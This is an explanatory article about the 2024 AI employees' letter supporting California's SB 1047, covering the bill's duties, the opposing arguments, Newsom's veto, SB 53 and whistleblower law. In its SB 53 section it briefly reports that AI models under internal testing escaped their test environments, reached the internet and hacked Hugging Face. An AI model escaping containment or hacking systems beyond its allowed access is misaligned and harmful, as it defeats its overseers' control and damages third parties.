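# The September 2024 letter from AI company employees urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047

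## The bill and the letter

On 9 September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The state legislature had passed it at the end of August. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. OpenAI, Meta and Google, which owns DeepMind, opposed the bill, so some signers were publicly contradicting their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

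Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill when Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. A California law could still apply to much of the industry. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state in the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training both took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also applied to developers who fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing covered model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds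 would have risen only with inflation. A firm that trained its own model for $50 million would therefore have remained outside the bill however cheap computing became.

SB 1047 would have applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. The legislature defined a developer as any person or company that performs the initial training of a covered model, with no condition about location. Some press reports got this wrong. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, for example, described the bill as covering only developers based in California.

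The duties all referred back to one defined term, "critical harm". It took in four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or on a model's precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- conduct by a model with little human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with the same threshold of casualties or damage;
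- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The covered model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information the model gave out did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information in other public sources. The definition did not cover job losses, biased decisions or deepfakes unless they led to a catastrophe of this size.

The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

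The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would manage the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, identify the conditions that would lead to a shutdown, and address the risk of someone later modifying the model in a dangerous way. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer would publish the protocol with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages removed, and the attorney general could request the unredacted version.

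Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could neither release the model nor use it internally for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law. The developer ran the tests and judged the risk itself, and did not need a licence or approval from the state.

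The bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. It also required an executive ranked chief technology officer or higher to sign an annual statement of compliance, and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's output). Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the authorities, and included a plan for a public computing cluster that depended on later funding.

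The strictness of these requirements depended on the phrase "reasonable care". The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "the default standard in common law", the body of rules judges have built up through cases. A developer would have had to act as a careful company would in its position, but not to prove that a model could do no harm. The drafters listed some factors for courts to weigh: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated its risks. None of these was conclusive, which would have given courts room to adapt but left companies unable to know in advance exactly how much testing was enough.

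The state attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order against the developer.

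### From introduction to veto

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15 August | An Assembly committee approves it with amendments, 11–3 |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The employees publish their letter; the bill reaches the governor |
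| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Secondary accounts disagree about the final votes. On the evening of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 votes in favor in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*. She probably had an early tally, since 41 is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The counts in the table match the legislative history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy and *Vote Record* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), an opponent of the bill, compiled for its members.

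The letter's signers were endorsing a milder bill than the one the Senate had passed in May. Wiener had amended it in August, largely in response to advice from industry. He dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In its place, the amended bill set up a nine-member board and gave several tasks, including updating the computing thresholds, to the existing Government Operations Agency (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state and replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had read as a demand for something close to a guarantee, with "reasonable care".

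Negotiations over the bill had ended by 9 September, when the clerks presented it to Newsom at 3 p.m. He had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. He vetoed it, objecting chiefly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. The legislature could have overridden the veto until 30 November but did not.

### Where the companies stood

OpenAI, Google, Meta and industry associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, they argued that the state should regulate the harms that come from using models, not how companies develop them, and that the bill would hurt innovation in California. OpenAI also wanted national policy to address these risks. According to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, the company quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, that businesses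 might incorporate in other jurisdictions or stop releasing models in California. Withholding models was the more serious threat, because incorporating elsewhere would not by itself have helped companies, given how the bill defined a developer.

Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and got many of them, assessed the amended version favourably but stopped short of a formal endorsement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this" and wrote that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Tech.co and the post on Astral Codex Ten reported this as support. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, came out in favour in a post on 26 August, writing that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill.

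Signing the letter put employees in different positions depending on where they worked. Signatories at xAI agreed with their company's owner. Those at Anthropic went somewhat further than their chief executive had. Those at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the governor to sign a bill that their employers wanted him to veto.

### What the signers wrote

The letter appeared on a website called Call to Lead. Axios and Tech.co quoted its main claims when it was published, and the reading below relies on those quotations. Neither outlet named an organiser. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in the coalition behind the bill. This makes the employees part of the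 sponsors' campaign in a broad sense, but does not show that the sponsors drafted the letter or collected the names.

The signers presented themselves as current and former employees of AI companies. The quoted passages contain no statement that they wrote in a personal capacity, but those employed by companies that opposed the bill were very unlikely to have been speaking for their employers.

The employees first said they believed "that the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They gave two examples, "expanded access to biological weapons" and "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", which both correspond to items in the bill's definition of critical harm. Their examples did not include the third item, a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight, but the words "such as" leave the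 list open.

This claim was modest by the standards of earlier letters from the same circles. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees had published the "Right to Warn" letter. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, opens with a passage from that letter listing risks from worsening inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. In the sentences the press quoted, the September signers mentioned only dangers that a governor could recognise from existing work on terrorism and infrastructure. They also hedged the timing with "may soon", so a person could accept their forecast while thinking that every model then on the market was safe.

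The signatories also presented the forecast as a belief. The quoted sentences cite no test result, internal document or incident, so any weight the claim had with Newsom had to come from the signatories' experience working where the models were built.

The signers' second claim was that it is "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harms, and to "implement reasonable safeguards against such risks". Their experience gave some weight to the judgement that this was feasible, since a common complaint about such rules is that nobody knows how to comply with them. "Appropriate" means that the company that builds the model should be responsible for the work. "Reasonable" is close to the bill's own standard of care.

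These sentences omit much of SB 1047, including the audits, the shutdown requirement, the penalties and the computing thresholds. Someone could agree with them about testing and safeguards and still oppose the bill, believing that companies should do these things voluntarily or that Congress should require them. The signers connected their general principle to this particular law with a cautious claim, quoted by Tech.co, that the bill "represents a meaningful step forward". They did not call it sufficient or the best law available. The week before, a group of academics that included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had similarly called the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk, according to Axios.

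The bill's text was already final, so the signers simply asked Newsom to sign it. They only had to persuade him that the bill was better than no bill, and they argued roughly that.

In the sentences the press quoted, the signers gave weapons, cyberattacks and companies' duty to test for both as their reasons for supporting the bill. None of those sentences mentions whistleblowers. Axios gave the bill's protections for employees a prominent place in its own description of the bill, which could lead readers to think the signers had made them a central reason for their support.

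## The argument for testing and safeguards, and the replies to it

The letter was short, and the signers left readers to supply some of the steps. Filled in, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks.
2. Companies can feasibly test whether their models could cause such harm.
3. It is appropriate for those companies to run the tests and adopt reasonable safeguards.
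4. SB 1047 would make this a legal duty, at an acceptable cost.
5. The governor should therefore sign it, even though nobody knows how large the risk is.

Working at a frontier company helps people judge some of these claims much more than others. People who build and evaluate models know what a test for hacking ability involves, how long it takes and how often the result is ambiguous, so their word that testing is feasible deserves weight. They also see new models before the public does, which helps them forecast what the next ones will do. Their experience helps less in judging whether a terrorist could turn a model's advice into a working weapon, since that also depends on materials and laboratory skill.

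An engineer at OpenAI has no special knowledge of whether a state statute is the right instrument, because that is a question about enforcement, cost and the division of power between California and Washington.

### Whether the tests were good enough

Opponents disputed whether the testing was feasible. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that no standardised test yet let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause critical harm, and that the bill relied on government guidance that did not exist. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight Californian Democrats in the House told Newsom much the same a week later.

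The best reply to the objection that models cannot be evaluated comes from OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Its letter against SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024) listed among the federal government's achievements the voluntary commitments on safety and evaluations that leading developers, including OpenAI, made to the White House in 2023. A company that has promised to evaluate its models can hardly argue that evaluation is impossible. Wiener made a similar argument in a press release that Longterm Wiki summarises, and added that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. That was nearly right. OpenAI did single out the safety protocols and the new state board, but it objected to California overseeing them rather than to what they would require.

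Lofgren's objection still holds on the narrower question of whether tests are reliable enough to base legal penalties on. The signers claimed only that companies could test their models, and the bill's reasonable-care standard left open how much testing was enough.

### Whether the harms were real

In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade associations and policy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Three days before the employees' letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups described threats "that in no way appear to be imminent".

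On the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters acknowledged that the dangerous abilities were ones "that models currently do not possess" but said that models trained in the next couple of years might have them. The signers were making a forecast, so the absence of past attacks is weak evidence against them. The research on existential threats doesn't answer their concern either, because a model would not need to learn anything by itself to give someone usable help in making a pathogen.

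Lofgren made a better version of the objection, arguing that misinformation and discrimination were already hurting people, while there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. That is a reasonable argument about what legislators should focus on. It would have been a stronger reason to reject SB 1047 if the legislature had been forced to choose between addressing current harms and catastrophic ones, but Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that same month, several on deepfakes and election misinformation.

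### Whether California should act

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should set the rules. It said that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It added that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. *California's SB 1047 moves closer to changing the AI landscape*, a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, went further and argued that if the models really were that dangerous, a state should not be regulating them at all.

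Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but pointed out that it had not, PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers, made the same reply and added that if Congress ever did legislate, "it can preempt CA legislation", according to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*. A federal statute can override a state one, so a California law need not have blocked a national law later.

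OpenAI's own examples of federal progress support this reply. It cited three bills in Congress that it had endorsed, which it said would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model. OpenAI also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

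OpenAI's argument that AI should be regulated at the federal level is sound in principle. But it justified a veto in September 2024 only if there was some prospect of a federal law, and OpenAI gave no reason to expect one.

### Open models and start-ups

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers of open models publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Li expected that few people would build on a model that its maker could be obliged to switch off, and that academic research would suffer most. Lofgren feared that companies would stop releasing open models.

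Supporters replied that the $100 million threshold kept start-ups and universities with smaller budgets outside the bill, and that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies that other people were running. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, listed the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

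The cost threshold does not remove the worry, because many small firms build on models that a company such as Meta trains at great expense and gives away. These firms would have had no duties under the bill but could have lost the free model. The Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes an open model on weapons data that the original developer never used. Under SB 1047, that developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care unless the fine-tuning was very expensive.

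SB 1047 did not demand guarantees, despite the Chamber's claim, but it did place a real burden on the open release of models. Supporters wanted some burden there because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The sentences the press quoted from the employees' letter did not discuss open models. The employees' claim that safeguards are feasible is weakest for these models, since a person who holds the weights can often train the safeguards away.

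### The charge that the bill was ill informed

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, wrote that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". KQED reported the line, and the Chamber later quoted it at the end of its veto request.

The bill already had expert support before the employees wrote their letter. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The employees added support from inside the companies that would have to comply, which made it hard to maintain that only outsiders who didn't understand the technology wanted the bill. Experts still disagreed, however. Li, whose standing in the field was undisputed, objected to the bill, and her objections carried weight in Congress.

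### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also accepted that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He therefore rejected OpenAI's main argument, although he vetoed the bill as the company wanted.

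Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

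Supporters found Newsom's reasoning incoherent. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom seemed to fault the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone believed SB 1047 should fail because it left small models alone. That is an exaggeration. The Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom on 6 September that equating size with risk made the bill "overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper models could cause critical harm unchecked. However, the Chamber used this objection only to argue for a veto and did not ask for rules on cheaper models.

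Newsom's position can be read as consistent. If regulation should follow use, then a small model that helps run a power grid deserves more scrutiny than a large one that answers customers' questions. But this approach does not fit the dangers that the bill and the employees had in mind, because someone planning a biological attack would not report that use to a regulator. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that a general model, once released, "will be used for whatever it can be used for", so only the developer can take precautions in time. That seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, but Newsom's approach makes more sense for hiring software or medical records.

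The point about small models bears indirectly on the employees' argument. They wrote about "the most powerful AI models", which assumes that danger rises with general capability. A cheap model that specialised in biology would be an exception. The bill would not have covered such a model, and it gave the state no way to lower the $100 million threshold. That was a reason to extend the bill, but hardly a reason to leave developers of the largest models with no duty to test them.

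Newsom also demanded evidence. He refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, or a study of how their abilities are developing. A later analysis for the California State Assembly called this the "evidence dilemma," because lawmakers who wait for proof of a danger may act too late, while those who act early may regulate the wrong thing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still amend the text.

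Newsom asked for evidence about dangerous AI capabilities, and the employees had given him little. The bill he vetoed would have required developers to collect some through its testing and record-keeping rules.

Newsom did not mention the employees or dispute their claim that companies can test for severe harms. The closest he came to disputing it was a remark that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving".

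### Whether the letter influenced Newsom

Newsom's veto message does not mention the employees, but it names no company, union or scientist on either side, so the omission is weak evidence that he ignored them. It is equally hard to infer from his concessions that the letter influenced him, since Hinton, Bengio and Wiener had been making the same case for weeks.

Newsom's public remarks in the days after 9 September pointed towards a veto. On 17 September he spoke of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to a note by the law firm Covington & Burling. Li had raised the same objection, and the employees had not answered it. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and recalled that she too had asked for a framework based on "empirical data".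 The similar wording suggests, but does not prove, that the opponents' letters reached Newsom.

Newsom said in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that the outcome of a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. The article also described his long friendships with technology executives and their donations to his campaigns. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that sum covered dozens of other policies too. Many supporters concluded that donors and lobbyists killed the bill. They may be right, but the donations and lobbying show that these groups had access, and nobody has shown what decided the outcome. The letter was not enough to get the bill signed, and it is unknown whether it made the decision closer.

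### "May soon", two years later

The employees forecast a risk, so the fair test of their forecast is whether models gained the dangerous abilities, not whether anyone has yet used them to kill people.

OpenAI supplied the first strong confirmation on biology in June 2025, nine months after the letter, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the "high" level on its internal scale. A model at that level could give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to create a known biological threat. This was a forecast about OpenAI's own products, which it had some interest in making sound powerful. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Newsom's own advisers, found the same month that the evidence of models contributing to weapons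 risks had grown.

The cyber evidence is firmer. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure that the model brought a practical gain in finding them. An attacker needs to do both, but exploiting a known flaw is often the harder step, and many organisations are slow to fix published flaws.

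The letter's warning that AI models "may soon" pose severe risks has held up well for cyberattacks, with supporting evidence appearing within about 19 months. For biological weapons, the support comes from the judgement of the developers and the state's advisers, which is weaker evidence than a measured jump in ability. The employees' claim that testing and safeguards are feasible has also held up well, since Anthropic assessed a model, judged it dangerous and held it back. Opponents of SB 1047 can fairly reply that Anthropic did so without the bill.

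### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes to help lead the "trajectory analysis". Their group's report dealt with frontier models, not applications, as the summary *California Reframes AI Regulations* points out, so the panel did not follow the approach Newsom had favoured in the veto message. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) included a supportive statement from the three panel leaders in its announcement.

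SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted in 2025 the kind of size test he had rejected a year earlier. The duties on developers are lighter:

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
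| Testing | Assess each model for critical harm before release | Publish a summary of the risk assessments made under the company's own plan |
| Safeguards | Take reasonable care | Apply those in the company's own plan |
| Unreasonable risk | No release | No equivalent rule |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
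| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for a later violation | $1 million per violation |

The most important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is who decides whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. The employees had asked for "reasonable safeguards", and under SB 1047 a court could have found a company's safeguards unreasonable. Under SB 53 the state can punish a large developer for breaking its published promises, but a developer can reduce that risk by promising little.

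SB 53 also defines the danger differently. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with biological weapons counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a power grid by a person using a model for help would probably fall outside the definition.

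In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. For most types of reportable incident, the law requires injury, death or a full catastrophe. The episode also complicates the employees' claim about feasibility, because OpenAI was able to test these models but failed to contain them during the tests.

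On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information, which closely matches what had happened to Hugging Face. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Wiener and legislators from other states went further in 2026, urging the companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside verification, according to Wiener's office.

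In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, but two years later it asked the state to regulate them more strictly. It did not ask for SB 1047's audits or its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would already have applied before and during training. It is less certain that the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, because it counted only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

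## What protection employees had when they spoke out

When the law does not require a company to report a danger, the public may learn of it only from an employee. Because SB 1047 left developers to judge their own tests, the state attorney general would often have needed an employee to reveal that a company had tested carelessly or hidden the results. The September signers did not mention whistleblowing in the sentences the press quoted, but current and former employees of the same companies had raised it twice that summer.

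### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. William Saunders, a researcher who resigned in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that people who didn't sign would "lose all the equity", according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press. He said the agreement also forbade people to tell anyone they had signed it, which helps explain why few outsiders knew about it.

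Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down because of media coverage, and that the law offered him little protection. All three campaign for AI whistleblowers, but they are right about the law in force at the time.

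OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024, so its former employees could sign the September letter without risking their equity in this way. They still had duties of confidentiality, which may be one reason the quoted sentences cite no test results or internal documents.

### The letters of June and August 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which Broad-Cavanagh, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, summarises roughly as follows:

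1. Companies should stop using non-disparagement terms to deter whistleblowing.
2. They should give employees an anonymous way to report safety concerns.
3. They should support a culture of open criticism.
4. They should not retaliate against employees who go outside the company after internal processes have failed.

Broad-Cavanagh wrote the article for Katz Banks Kumin, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and has an interest in stronger protections. The signers of the June letter complained that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect only people who report violations, while the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

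Saunders and Kokotajlo had both signed that letter. On 22 August, after OpenAI opposed SB 1047, they wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. They alleged that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They acknowledged that none of this had caused a catastrophe.

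The two people who made these accusations had fallen out with their employer, although they linked to press reports for most of their claims. Their argument for the bill does not depend on every accusation being right. OpenAI and other developers had already promised much of what SB 1047 required, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Outsiders could not easily check whether the companies kept those promises, and Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that employees "will be the first to know" if a developer does something seriously unsafe.

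### What SB 1047 would have changed

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have protected employees who took information to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. An employee would have needed "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. An employee who met this standard would have kept the protection even if the report turned out to be wrong.

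The second ground addressed the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. The bill's operative text extends it to any AI model, including those below the size thresholds, although Broad-Cavanagh and the digest at the front of the bill describe it as applying to covered models.

The bill's definition of an employee included corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The ban on retaliation also applied to firms that supplied contractors. Covering contractors would have mattered in practice. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The additions to the definition did not mention former employees, although some of the September signers had already left their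 companies.

Developers would also have had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who used it a monthly update on the investigation. They would have had to show the reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors who were not implicated, and keep the records for seven years.

The bill would have prevented OpenAI from using its exit agreement to stop a protected report to the attorney general, but these provisions did not ban the agreement outright or forbid a company to demand that employees stay silent in public. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised the bill for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they thought struck a careful balance with the companies' intellectual property. A warning might still have reached the public, because the attorney general or Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint in the public interest,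 with confidential and dangerous details removed.

### The law already in force

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects a worker who has reasonable cause to believe that the law was violated and reports this to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to deal with it. According to LawAI, the section does not cover contractors and applies only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. It would therefore have been of little use to DeepMind's staff in London.

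The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies and some of their subsidiaries when they report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. OpenAI was a private company, so the act did not cover its staff, as Broad-Cavanagh notes. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but a warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen is not a report of fraud unless the company has misled investors about that risk. Dismissed workers in California can also sue for wrongful discharge, but they generally need to identify a law that the employer violated.

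Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024 that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". Her point applies to SB 1047 because each safety duty in the bill would have given employees another possible violation to report. Section 1102.5 would have protected those reports even without the bill's own whistleblower provisions.

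### One warning under three laws

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company in California tests a new model and comes to believe it could help a small group build a biological weapon. The company has broken no law. She sends her results to the attorney general, and the company fires her for it.

| | Labor Code 1102.5, as in 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
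| What she must have reasonable cause to believe | The company violated a law | A model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Whose reports count | Any employee's | Any employee's, and some contractors' and advisers' | Those of employees responsible for certain safety risks |
| Who may receive the report | A government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can act | The attorney general or Labor Commissioner | The attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a responsible colleague who can act |
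| Is she protected? | No | Yes | Only if her job qualifies |

Under the law in 2024, the engineer loses because she does not believe that anyone broke the law. She would have to reasonably believe that the company had violated a statute or regulation.

Under SB 1047 she would have won if her employer developed a covered model and she had good grounds for her belief. A biological attack with mass casualties would have counted as critical harm, and her job would have made no difference. But she would have been safer going to the attorney general than to her manager, because the bill explicitly banned retaliation only for reports to the two state offices. The topics listed for the anonymous internal channel included legal violations and failure to tell employees about known risks, but not danger by itself.

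Under the whistleblower section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a "covered employee" may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it results from a catastrophic risk. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if the casualties could exceed 50, so the danger the engineer feared would probably qualify.

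The engineer's job might not qualify her for protection. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If she evaluates models for dangerous abilities, she is very likely covered. If she works on making training faster and ran the tests out of curiosity, she probably isn't, and she is left with only section 1102.5, which doesn't help her. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify, but notes that a court could read the phrase narrowly enough to cover only part of a safety team.

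SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in one respect. It protects a covered engineer who takes her concern to her manager or to a federal authority. If she is dismissed and sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had, only weeks earlier, opposed the launch of a product and warned about the safety of children. OpenAI denied any link between her warnings and the dismissal, and she denies the misconduct it cited. But a child-safety problem would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an employee in that position would probably need to point to a violation of some law.

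### The late changes to SB 53

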